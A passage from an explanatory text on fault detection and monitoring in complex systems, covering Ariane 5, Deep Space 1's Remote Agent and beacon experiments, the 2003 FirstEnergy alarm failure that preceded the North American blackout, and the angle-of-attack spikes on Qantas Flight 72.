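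The next two flights did not repeat the accident, but this is weak evidence that the new fault handling works. Le Lann notes in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that both flew with the alignment function switched off after lift-off, so the original exception could not recur.

### What a readable fault message would have changed

The inertial units sent their diagnostics over the same link as their flight data, and the program that steered the rocket couldn't distinguish between them. Le Lann traces this to an unstated assumption in the on-board computer's design that a failed unit would go silent. The units' specification instead called for a failure indication. Either approach could have worked if the computer and the units had both been designed for it. Le Lann proposes two separate programs in the on-board computer, one to fly the rocket and one to handle fault messages.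 ESA's remedy, as de Dalmau and Gigou describe it, included a complete catalogue of the information likely to pass between the computer and the equipment.

With a distinct message, the on-board computer would not have commanded full nozzle deflection on the basis of a diagnostic code. It could have held the nozzles in place or followed another plan for a double failure, if it had one. The rocket might have flown a little longer, but it would still have had no attitude data. Lions concludes that the loss of the mission was inevitable once both units had stopped, and Le Lann agrees that separating the messages would not have saved the flight.

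A more detailed message would hardly have helped. If the standby unit had reported that the rocket's horizontal velocity had made its alignment function overflow, the on-board computer could in principle have told the active unit to stop its own alignment function. But it would have had 72 milliseconds to do so, and only a program written for exactly this fault could have used the information. Engineers who had foreseen the fault would have removed it instead of writing such a program.

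The investigators could use the diagnosis, but they had trouble getting it. The rocket was designed to transmit the details of only the first inertial unit to fail. The active unit failed second, so its record existed only in its own memory, which had landed somewhere in about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. Recovery teams found both units, and the active unit's record helped the board reconstruct the sequence of events. The board recommended sending more data to the ground whenever any component fails, so that investigators would depend less on finding the wreckage.

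## Deep Space 1: a spacecraft that diagnosed itself

The computer that steered Ariane 5 could not interpret the fault message it received. Three years later, in May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, a program designed to interpret such evidence, by giving it control of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to try out twelve new technologies. Remote Agent handled the hardware faults its developers simulated, but a mistake in its own code stopped it partway through its plan, and it couldn't diagnose that mistake.

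Most spacecraft follow a list of timed commands from Earth. Remote Agent received goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three main parts:

- The *planner* turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, which took 50 to 90 minutes.
- The *executive* broke each task into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software and checked the results.
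- *Livingstone*, the diagnosis engine, worked out the condition of the hardware and recommended repairs to the executive.

On a conventional mission, a fault usually halts the spacecraft's activities until engineers on Earth deal with it. Designers pay for fail-operational behaviour only for critical manoeuvres, such as entering orbit around Saturn. Remote Agent aimed to make it affordable the rest of the time. If Livingstone's repairs failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan from the planner that allowed for the broken part.

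### How model-based diagnosis works

A conventional fault-protection program contains rules that link particular symptoms to particular responses. Livingstone, which Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, introduced, starts from a description of the hardware and works out what the symptoms mean. It does this in four steps:

1. The model lists the *modes* each component can be in, both normal and failed, and how the component behaves in each. On Deep Space 1, a switch could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, among other modes.
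2. When the executive sends a command, Livingstone uses the model to predict what the sensors should read afterwards.
3. It compares the prediction with the actual readings.
4. If they differ, it searches for the most probable combination of modes that is consistent with the readings.

The descriptions are qualitative. The model might include the fact that current flows through a closed switch, but not the number of amps. This makes the model easier to write and less likely to need changes when engineers learn more about the hardware.

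Suppose the executive commands a camera's power switch to turn off, and the switch's position sensor still reads "on". Suppose also that the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck on, the sensor has a 1 in 200 chance of being stuck on, and the two faults are independent. (These figures are invented for the example.) The possible explanations are:

| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Is the camera still drawing current? |
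|---|---|---|
| Only the sensor is stuck | About 1 in 200 | No |
| Only the switch is stuck | About 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Both are stuck | 1 in 200,000 | Yes |

The position sensor reads "on" under all of these explanations, so its reading doesn't show which is correct. The best guess is that only the sensor is stuck, but acting on that guess would be wrong about one time in six.

A current sensor on the same circuit would help. Suppose it has a 1 in 500 chance of giving a wrong reading. If it shows that current is flowing, the first explanation requires two broken sensors, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A stuck switch is 100 times as likely. If it shows no current, the position sensor is almost certainly at fault. The sensors don't have to be perfect, because the model treats them as components that can fail.

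Deep Space 1 had too many possible combinations of modes for Livingstone to check them all. Its model included 12 switches with seven modes each and 12 position sensors with four modes each, which alone give more than 10¹⁷ combinations. Livingstone avoids checking most of them by looking for conflicts. In the example, "the switch is working" and "the position sensor is working" can't both be true, so Livingstone can rule out every combination that contains both, whatever the rest of the spacecraft is doing. It can then try the most probable remaining combination.

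Some different faults produce the same readings no matter how many sensors the spacecraft has. A switch may be stuck because its driver circuit has failed or because too much current has welded its contacts together. Bernard and colleagues saw no need to model the difference if both faults look the same and have the same remedy. On the four levels of report, Livingstone identified which part had failed and what could still be done, but often not why it had failed.

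An ambiguity matters more if the possible faults need different remedies. Engineers can search for such cases before launch with a program that runs two copies of the model on the same commands, one copy with the first fault and the other with the second. If the program finds a case where the two copies' readings never differ, no diagnosis engine can use those readings to tell the faults apart, and the designers have to add a sensor or find a remedy that works for both.

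Every model is also incomplete, so most components in Livingstone's model had an "unknown" mode that was consistent with any behaviour. This let Livingstone identify a failed component even if nobody had foreseen how it would fail. The tables analysts use to calculate diagnostic coverage have no such entry. But an unforeseen fault still has to change a reading before Livingstone can detect it, and "unknown" gives little guidance on how to repair it.

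### The simulated faults

The team couldn't count on anything breaking during the experiment, so it fed Remote Agent false sensor readings. The team prepared several simulated faults for the flight, each requiring a different kind of response.

The first was a camera switch stuck on. The executive and Livingstone tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, then classified the switch as permanently stuck. This made the current plan impossible, so the planner produced another in which the camera stayed on. (The mission's managers had asked the team not to keep switching the real camera off, because they were worried about temperature changes. The simulated fault prevented that too.)

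Another fault cut communication with a device on the spacecraft's data bus, the shared line that connects its equipment. Resetting the device's connection to the bus fixed the problem and let the plan continue.

The third was a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone could infer from the error in the spacecraft's attitude that one of a particular pair of valves was stuck. It couldn't identify which one, but switching to a different control mode would work in either case. The journalist John McHale reports that Remote Agent compensated by changing to another set of thrusters. He also quotes a comparison with a warning light that may mean trouble in the engine or in the sensor that triggers it, and says Remote Agent correctly distinguished between such cases.

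JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) and the team's own reports both state that the flight achieved all of its objectives. This is good evidence that the software could diagnose faults and recover from them on a real spacecraft, but weaker evidence about how often its diagnoses would be right. The objectives required the team to demonstrate each ability, not to measure an error rate, and the team had chosen faults that were already in the model.

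### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. About 20 hours later, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't commanded the ion engine to shut down as expected. The engine was still thrusting, but the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger.

The cause was a timing error in the executive, which ran several *threads*, or sequences of instructions that take turns using the processor. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how two of them became stuck:

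1. The first thread checked a counter to see whether the second had signalled a new event. It hadn't, so the first thread decided to wait for one.
2. Before the first thread actually began waiting, the second signalled an event. This raised the counter, but no thread was waiting to receive the signal.
3. The first thread had already checked the counter, so it went to sleep until the next event.
4. The second thread couldn't produce another event until it received a signal from the first.

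Each thread was now waiting for the other, which is called a *deadlock*. The programmers had added the counter to prevent missed events, but it worked only if no event occurred between the check and the wait. The usual solution is to make these two steps a *critical section*, which other threads can't interrupt.

The gap was so short that testing had never exposed it. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the threads had run through the same sequence thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in another part of the executive using a *model checker*, a program that tries every order in which the threads might run. But the code that failed in flight was written after that study.

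After the failure, Havelund and colleagues took the source code and gave themselves a weekend to find the error without help from the developers. They picked out about 700 lines by eye and built a simplified model of the suspicious part, in which the model checker found the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, since they had heard that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive, and they recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, a method that tries every order of events is much better suited to this kind of error than one that runs the program and finds the error only if the bad order happens to come up.

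### How the ground team recognised it

Remote Agent never reported that it was stuck. The ground team noticed because they knew what should have happened by then. Before the flight, the team had produced a file of predicted events, and Remote Agent sent a message as it carried out each activity. A ground display called ExecView marked overdue activities.

The other messages narrowed down the cause by showing that Remote Agent was still running and hadn't abandoned its plan. They also showed that the whole plan had stopped advancing, so the problem wasn't just one unsent command. The executive could still accept simple commands from Earth, so the team used them to collect more information before ending the experiment. By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the error.

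Remote Agent's parts also sent heartbeats, but to detect this deadlock, a monitor had to check whether the plan was making progress.

The ground team was in effect doing its own model-based diagnosis, by predicting what the software would do and investigating when it did something else. This can produce false alarms. On Monday the planner had searched for its first plan differently from an identical planner on the ground, which worried the team. The spacecraft turned out to have a different file of target asteroids, so the two planners were solving slightly different problems. More seriously, ExecView couldn't handle missing messages and sometimes showed the wrong state of the plan.

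### Why Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock

Livingstone's model contained switches, valves, thrusters, sensors and other hardware, but not the threads of the executive. The last relevant command was for the engine to thrust, and the engine was thrusting, so there was also no unexpected reading to explain. Livingstone compared the effects of commands with predictions, so it couldn't detect that the executive had failed to send one.

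The developers could have added the executive to the model as a component with two modes, "running" and "blocked", and used an overdue task as the symptom. This would have helped only if a separate program had tracked the deadlines. Even then, Livingstone sent its diagnoses to the executive and relied on it to carry out repairs, so it would have been reporting the fault to the part that was stuck. This is an example of the limit on self-testing described earlier. An independent monitor with the power to restart the executive could have dealt with the deadlock without knowing its cause.

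Deep Space 1 had independent protection against some failures of Remote Agent. A single command, from Earth or from the ordinary fault-protection software, could shut the experiment down and return control to the flight software. But the spacecraft itself was healthy, so the ground team ended the experiment rather than the fault-protection software.

The team wrote a fix and a new six-hour test overnight. The mission's managers accepted the test but refused to install the fix, because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur in six hours. Their decision was probably sensible, since a hurried fix can introduce a worse error, and the team had prepared a procedure in case the deadlock returned.

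Friday's test had a different problem. As the ion engine was starting up, a message about its state was lost before it reached Remote Agent. From then on, Remote Agent had the wrong information about the engine. The mistake happened to be harmless, and the rest of the test went ahead. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message disappeared, but say that resending the sensor values at regular intervals would have prevented the problem. Without those repeats, the software couldn't distinguish an unchanged value from a missing update.

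### Reducing a spacecraft's health to four tones

Remote Agent sent the ground an average of about 10 bits per second, including a current diagnosis for each device. Another experiment on Deep Space 1 tried to manage with much less. DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, describe a system in which the spacecraft assessed its own health and sent one of four radio tones:

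| Tone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected, and there is no need to download engineering data |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened, such as a device resetting itself, so make contact when convenient |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft's condition may get worse or data may be lost |
| Urgent | A critical component has failed and the spacecraft can't recover without help |

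The tones indicate how soon the ground team needs to act, but not what the fault is. Knowing the urgency is enough for the team to decide whether to book time on one of the large antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. A smaller antenna can pick up the tone, usually within 15 minutes, while a full download takes four to eight hours.

If the tone calls for a download, the spacecraft first sends the ground team an overall summary, then detailed records from around the time of each anomaly and occasional readings from all the other sensors. The detailed records include readings from sensors related to the one that crossed its alarm limit, so engineers have some evidence about the cause.

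This arrangement can reveal a problem sooner even though the spacecraft sends less data. If an ion engine stops just after a weekly download, the ground team may not find out for a week or more, and the spacecraft could miss its destination. Sending tones between downloads could reduce the delay to a few days or less.

The flight tested the signalling much more thoroughly than the spacecraft's ability to request help when it needed it. Deep Space 1 sent tones at scheduled times, for about 30 minutes each, because transmitting them took power from the engine. In three of the four calibration sessions, the team chose the tones in advance without telling the people who had to detect them. In the last, the software on the spacecraft selected the tone. The spacecraft also carried software to send the urgent tone if it had a fault it couldn't correct, but the team never switched this on.

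A nominal tone is also only as reliable as the self-assessment it is based on. During the deadlock the hardware was healthy, so a tone set by sensor limits might well have stayed nominal while the engine kept running past its planned shutdown.

### What a missing tone means

The beacon system had no tone for "unable to transmit". Silence could mean that the spacecraft had a serious fault, its antenna was pointing away from Earth, the beacon was off, or the receiver had missed a weak signal.

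The experiment aimed to detect at least 95% of tones. Suppose it detected exactly 95%, and the chance that the spacecraft had lost the ability to transmit was 1 in 1,000 at the first of a series of scheduled sessions. If no tone was detected at that session, the chance would rise to about 2%. It would reach 29% after two missed tones in a row and 89% after three. These figures assume that each missed signal has a separate cause. A receiver set to the wrong frequency would miss every tone, so trying a different antenna would be better than continuing to listen with the same one.

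As with any heartbeat, silence is useful evidence here only because the ground expects a tone at a particular time.

### When a spacecraft cannot speak or hear

Spacecraft have a simpler protection for when diagnosis fails or nobody on Earth can help in time. In *safe mode*, a spacecraft stops its planned activities, turns off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. Safe mode is meant to keep the spacecraft powered and at a tolerable temperature while engineers investigate. It doesn't require a diagnosis, so it can be the right response even to a fault that nobody foresaw.

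But safe mode can delay a mission's work. Deep Space 1 entered it on 6 May 1999, shortly before the Remote Agent experiment, and took about a week to recover fully. Partly because of this delay, the experiment had to fit into one week instead of three. Safe mode can also be dangerous at the wrong moment. A probe that stops its engine while entering orbit may fly past the planet, so designers work hard to keep such manoeuvres going after a fault.

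If a spacecraft in safe mode can receive but not transmit, controllers can still send it commands, such as one to switch to a backup transmitter. If it can't receive, they can't command it. A *command-loss timer* covers this case. The spacecraft restarts the timer whenever it receives a valid command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats this as a possible radio fault and tries alternatives, such as a backup receiver or a different antenna. This works even if the transmitter has also failed.

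The timer is a heartbeat check in reverse, in which Earth sends the signal and the spacecraft monitors it. A shorter timer detects a failed receiver sooner but causes more false alarms, in which the spacecraft switches away from a working receiver because the ground team hasn't sent anything.

Beacon operations make this choice harder. DeCoste and colleagues expected a spacecraft might go a month or so without needing help. If controllers sent no commands in that time, the timer would have to be set for more than a month. They can avoid this by sending a harmless command every few days to restart the timer, even when the tone is nominal.

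## The 2003 North American blackout: an alarm system that stopped without notice

Controllers on Earth would have noticed a missing tone from Deep Space 1 because they expected tones at set times. A power company's alarms follow no schedule, so silence can mean either that the grid is healthy or that the alarm system has broken down. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, broke down without notice, and for almost an hour and a half the operators took its silence to mean that the grid was normal. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of the US cost ranging from $4 billion to $10 billion.

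The alarm failure was only one of the causes. The Task Force also blames FirstEnergy's failure to trim trees, its poor understanding of its own network, and weak support from the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated the region's grid.

### An hour and a half without alarms

FirstEnergy's operators used an energy management system, a group of computers that collected and displayed readings from substations and sent commands back. One program checked the readings and raised an alarm if, for example, a line disconnected or a voltage left its permitted range. Operators depend on these alarms because nobody can watch every reading at once.

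| Time | Computers and control room | Transmission lines |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | |
| 14:20–14:25 | Some remote terminals stop working | |
| 14:27 | | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | |
| 15:05 | | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and fails |
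| 15:08 | Support staff restart the first server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32 | | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton fails for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells support staff that nothing is updating | |
| 16:06 | | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the failures start to spread |
| 16:13 | | More than 500 generating units have shut down |

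A manager at GE Energy, which made the software, describes the original fault in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). A coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. The program never finished the event it was working on, so new events piled up until they overflowed its input buffers.

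The Task Force found that the alarms and event log had stopped, while most of the system kept collecting valid readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. The usual account, that the operators' screens showed old values, is therefore only partly right. After both servers failed, some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed this, although someone mentions "flatlining" in a conversation recorded at 15:01. The screens also took up to 59 seconds to refresh at times, instead of the usual 1 to 3.

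An operator who looked up the right circuit breaker could have found that a line was out. But without an alarm, the operators had no particular reason to look, and FirstEnergy didn't have the wall map that many control rooms use to show the whole network.

The alarm program had failed silent, meaning that it stopped instead of sending wrong alarms. This was also a silent failure, because the operators received no notice that the program had stopped.

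### Why the backup and the restart did not help

When the first server failed, its programs moved automatically to the backup, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. The transfer would have worked well if the first server had simply broken down. Ariane 5's spare unit had the same design fault as the active one, and FirstEnergy's spare also received a program that had already stalled.

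The restart at 15:08 seemed to succeed. The start-up diagnostics correctly confirmed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, because a program stuck in an infinite loop still counts as running. But the diagnostics didn't check whether the alarm program was turning new readings into alarms, and the support staff didn't check this with the operators. If the staff had, the operators might have discovered the problem at about 15:08 instead of 15:42.

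The staff had done only what they called a "warm" reboot, which restarted one server. A "cold" reboot would have shut down and restarted the whole system. They discussed one with the operators after 15:42 but decided against it, because it might take a long time and would leave the operators with even less information while the grid was in trouble. The decision was reasonable given what they knew. They didn't learn until a call with GE that evening that only a cold reboot would bring the alarms back. They did one early the next morning, and it worked.

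### What the support staff and the callers knew

The computers paged the support staff when the remote terminals failed, and again when each server failed. The staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. Yet the Task Force found no indication that they told the control room, either when they began work at 14:54 or when they finished the restart. After the restart, they assumed the alarms were working again. So the system detected and reported some of its own faults, but to people who weren't running the grid.

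What the operators knew is less clear. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but he may have written it later. The Task Force also gives inconsistent accounts of who reported the alarm failure at 15:42. In one passage the support staff tell the control room, but in others an operator tells them, and the quoted phone transcript supports this second version: "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers". ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reports that the control room's lights had flickered a minute earlier.

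By then outsiders had been contradicting the alarm system for over an hour. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called FirstEnergy to ask about its disconnection at 14:27. FirstEnergy's operators had not noticed it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, and the operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP, now also misled by the lack of alarms, decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke".

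More calls began arriving at about 15:35. Operators at two power plants, one of them nuclear, reported voltage spikes, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened nearby. MISO called about a possible overload. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a problem, but thought it was on somebody else's system. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a fault but named the wrong line, and the operator could see that the line they named was carrying power.

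AEP had a record of an event, while FirstEnergy had only the absence of an alarm, which is weak evidence if the alarm channel may be dead, as calculated earlier. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one operator told investigators he wasn't surprised they had failed again. Two calls about the same line should have been enough reason to check its breakers on the screen.

MISO should have provided a second check, but its own software wasn't working properly. At about 12:15 its state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the grid from the available measurements, produced a bad result. An analyst turned off its automatic schedule to investigate, fixed the problem, forgot to turn the schedule back on and went to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40, and the program wasn't fully working again until 16:04. MISO also received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened,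 but its displays didn't connect them to the loss of a line.

An earlier warning would have given FirstEnergy a better chance of preventing the blackout. Investigators calculated that the blackout would have been averted if 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, had been cut before the Sammis–Star line disconnected. The operators realized at 15:42 that the alarms had failed, which left them 24 minutes to do this. They would have had almost two hours if they had learned of the failure when it happened. But they would still have had to search through screens to find the failed lines, and then deliberately cut power to their own customers. They had no simulator training for such an emergency, and FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand.

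### How GE found the fault

About half a dozen GE employees, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, searched roughly a million lines of code. According to The Register, they reproduced the failure in a laboratory by feeding alarms to the program while slowing parts of it down. The error could occur only if two events happened within milliseconds of each other, and the delays made this more likely. They identified the error about eight weeks after the blackout. Like the deadlock on Deep Space 1, it depended on an order of events that ordinary testing rarely produces.

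GE sent a fix to all its customers, more than 100 utilities. ADTmag's *Don't shoot the developer* (2004) quotes an order requiring FirstEnergy to install all necessary fixes until it replaced the system. FirstEnergy had decided before the blackout to replace it.

GE's manager said that the software had run for over three million hours without triggering the bug, and doubted that more testing would have found it. But a bug that strikes once in a million hours on average has about a 5% chance of not appearing in three million. A hundred utilities running the software around the clock accumulate about 876,000 hours a year, so a bug that rare would still strike one of them about once a year on average. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist whom The Register also quotes, argued that software makers were ignoring research on how to build more reliable programs. He may well be right, but a utility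 can't assume that its supplier has removed every such bug, so it also needs a way to find out when the alarms have stopped.

### A monitor for the alarm system

The Task Force notes that an alarm system can also warn operators of its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's lacked this function. Such a warning won't reach operators, though, if it has to pass through the stalled program.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, now has a rule on this, TOP-010, which NERC (2015) traces to a project that began in 2009. Requirement R4, as WECC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* reproduces it, applies to organisations that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand. Each must have "an alarm process monitor that provides notification(s) to its System Operators" when its alarm processor fails.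 The notice must reach the operators, so FirstEnergy's pages to its support staff would not have met the requirement. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* gives reliability coordinators such as MISO the same duty.

An earlier draft required the monitor to be "independent". NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the drafters removed the word for clarity. The monitor may be a separate system or another application within the same system, but it must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. A monitor on FirstEnergy's alarm server might have met this condition for a while, since the server kept running for 27 minutes after the last alarm. A separate machine is safer because a monitor on the same server would have been little use if the server had crashed first.

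The standard is weaker in the evidence it accepts. A utility can submit operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications as proof that it complies, but a specification shows only that somebody designed a monitor, not that the monitor works.

The "(i)" marks a revision that followed a September 2016 order from the federal energy regulator. According to NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1*, the revision changed the risk ratings of the requirements on data quality, which are separate from R4. TOP-010 relies on a companion standard, TOP-003, to identify the data that operators need. Texas RE, the regional reliability body, lists a new version of TOP-003 for enforcement from April 2029.

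### Time stamps and a visible heartbeat

Under the data-quality requirements, utilities must have criteria for judging their data and a way to show its quality to operators. NERC's examples include flagging a reading as stale, perhaps with a colour code, when it hasn't updated within a set time.

A time stamp lets an operator tell whether a voltage reading has stayed the same or stopped updating. The stamp should record when the substation took the measurement. If the control room's computer instead adds the time whenever it redraws the screen, an old reading will look new.

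Time stamps could have revealed that FirstEnergy's charts had flat-lined, but not that its alarms had failed, because most of the readings were current. A time stamp on the latest alarm would help only a little, since an old alarm may just mean that nothing has triggered another one since.

A visible heartbeat removes this ambiguity if it follows the same path as a real alarm. For example, the system could simulate a breaker opening and closing once a minute, and a clock on the operators' screens could advance only after the alarm processor handled each change. If the processor stalled, the clock would stop, and a program on another machine could sound a buzzer once the clock was more than two minutes behind. This would have warned FirstEnergy's operators within a few minutes of the last alarm, probably before the first line touched a tree at 14:27.

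This monitor can fail too. If the heartbeat comes from a different routine than the one that processes alarms, the clock may keep advancing while real alarms go unprocessed. If the second machine breaks down, the buzzer won't sound when the alarm system stops, and operators will notice the stopped clock only if they look at it.

*NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), from PJM, which coordinates a neighbouring part of the grid, describes similar problems with the links between control centres. In one case, maintenance on a backup power supply knocked out a firewall, and a network addressing problem then blocked the data even though the encrypted connection was still active. A monitor that checked only the connection would have missed this. In another, a connection failed and two servers both acted as the primary. Their databases no longer matched, and the energy management system needed a cold start.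 Each server may have looked healthy on its own, so a monitor would have had to compare the two to detect the problem.

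## Two Airbus flights and the marking of data as valid

The readings on FirstEnergy's flat-lined charts looked current because nothing marked them as old. Airliners reduce this risk by attaching a *validity flag* to each measurement that one computer sends to another, showing whether the sender has classed it as usable. The flag can mislead in either direction. On Qantas Flight 72, in October 2008, a faulty data unit marked wrong data as valid and the aircraft dived twice. On Air France Flight 447, in June 2009, the aircraft's systems treated true data as invalid, which stopped a stall warning while the aircraft was falling into the Atlantic. Both aircraft were Airbus A330s, but they carried different models of data unit, and only the Qantas unit failed.

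### What a validity flag means

An A330 has three air data inertial reference units. The air data part of each unit measures airspeed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The inertial part works out attitude and position, much as Ariane 5's units did. Both parts share a processor. If the angle of attack becomes too large, the wing *stalls*, meaning that it loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

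The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the Qantas accident for three years. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) lists the four flags a unit can attach to its data:

| Flag | What the sender means by it | How receivers treat the data in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | It has detected no problem with the data | Valid |
| No computed data | It can't compute a reliable value, for some reason other than its own failure | Invalid |
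| Failure warning | It has detected a failure that makes the data unreliable | Invalid |
| Functional test | It is running a test | Invalid |

"Valid" therefore means only that the sending unit has detected no fault. The flag is a self-test result attached to a number, and it has the same weakness as any other self-test. A unit's software can also fail to exclude bad data from the unit's own sensors. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up without a command north-west of Perth, after software in its single data unit treated readings from a failed accelerometer as valid.

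### Qantas Flight 72

At 12:40 local time, Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when unit 1 began to send *spikes*, or brief wrong values. The unit's processor was probably combining the value of one measurement with the label of another, so an altitude, for example, could arrive labelled as an angle of attack. The unit raised a fault message and flagged its inertial data as invalid, but it flagged most of its air data, including the spikes, as valid.

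The autopilot disconnected within two seconds and the captain took over. Two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched down, reaching 8.4 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could begin to climb back. Less than three minutes after the first dive it pitched down again, less steeply, and lost 400 feet.

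The first dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

### How spikes got past a comparison of three sources

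Airbus had designed the flight control computers to check the data as well as the flags. Each of the three computers received the angle of attack from all three units, ignored any value flagged as invalid, and compared the rest 25 times a second. If one value differed too much from the median (the middle value) for more than a second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

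For most measurements the computer then used the median, which one wrong value can't move far. For angle of attack, it used the average of sensor 1, on the left of the fuselage, and sensor 2, on the right. It didn't use the median because sensor 3 was also on the right, close to sensor 2. When an aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too.

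An average moves when either value is wrong, so Airbus added a filter:

1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed from the median by more than a set amount, the computer ignored the new readings and used its last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it accepted one new average without checking it against the other sensors or limiting how far it could jump.
3. It then went back to normal operation, in which the value could change only gradually.

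A single spike did no harm, because it was over before step 2. A second spike that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out got through. The first dive probably happened like this:

| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensors 2 and 3 | Angle the computer used | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) | 2.3° |
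| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) | 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° | 2.3° |

At 26 degrees the aircraft would be stalling, so the computer lowered the nose. Two separate protections responded to the same false value: one moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees, and the other added 6. The limit on gradual change then prolonged the error by slowing the value's return to the true angle. The captain's sidestick had no effect until the value fell below the threshold, about 1.8 seconds later.

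Unit 1's fault was harder to handle because it was intermittent. If the unit had been wrong continuously, the computers would have rejected it after one second.

The evidence for this sequence is partly indirect. The flight recorder stored the angle of attack once a second, while the unit sent it 16 times a second, so there is no full record of the spikes. But the recorder stored a value of 50.6 degrees just before each dive. Airbus fed the two-spike pattern into a simulator and reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators. Reproducing the second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

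Airbus designed the filter to fix an earlier problem. It had started with the algorithm from its smaller A320, which had no 1.2-second hold. On a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the system rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the hold. It chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring, and it required a fresh value at the end so that one hold couldn't run straight into another. Each decision was sensible, but together they created a moment when the computer would accept any value.

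In its safety assessment, Airbus had anticipated the danger of a pitch-down command that the crew couldn't counteract, and classed it as hazardous. The only cause it identified was two units sending wrong angles at the same time, with a calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told the investigators that it had also considered spikes from one unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle any single failure.

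### Why the built-in test missed the fault

The unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, estimated that its built-in test would detect 93.5% of all failures. For the processor module the figure was 98.5%, the highest of the five modules listed, and that module is probably where the spikes came from. The ATSB found no evidence that any of the tests had worked incorrectly. Several came close to the problem, but each missed it for a different reason:

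- Range checks looked for values outside set limits. The unit's output for angle of attack could be anything from −40 to 90 degrees, so 50.6 degrees was within range.
- A loop test sent a dummy pattern of ones and zeros and read it back. This tested the transmitters and receivers, but not whether the processor had given them the right data.
- Another test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch in level flight. It needed the unit's own inertial data, which the same fault had corrupted. Even if it had worked, it would only have produced a maintenance record that the pilots couldn't see.
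- A fourth test compared the unit's angle of attack with those of the other two units and reported any difference above 3 degrees. It ran only during take-off.

The third test failed because the fault had disabled both the tester and what it was testing. The fourth was the kind of independent check that Preparata and colleagues' model requires, and it would have easily detected a difference of 48 degrees if it had been running.

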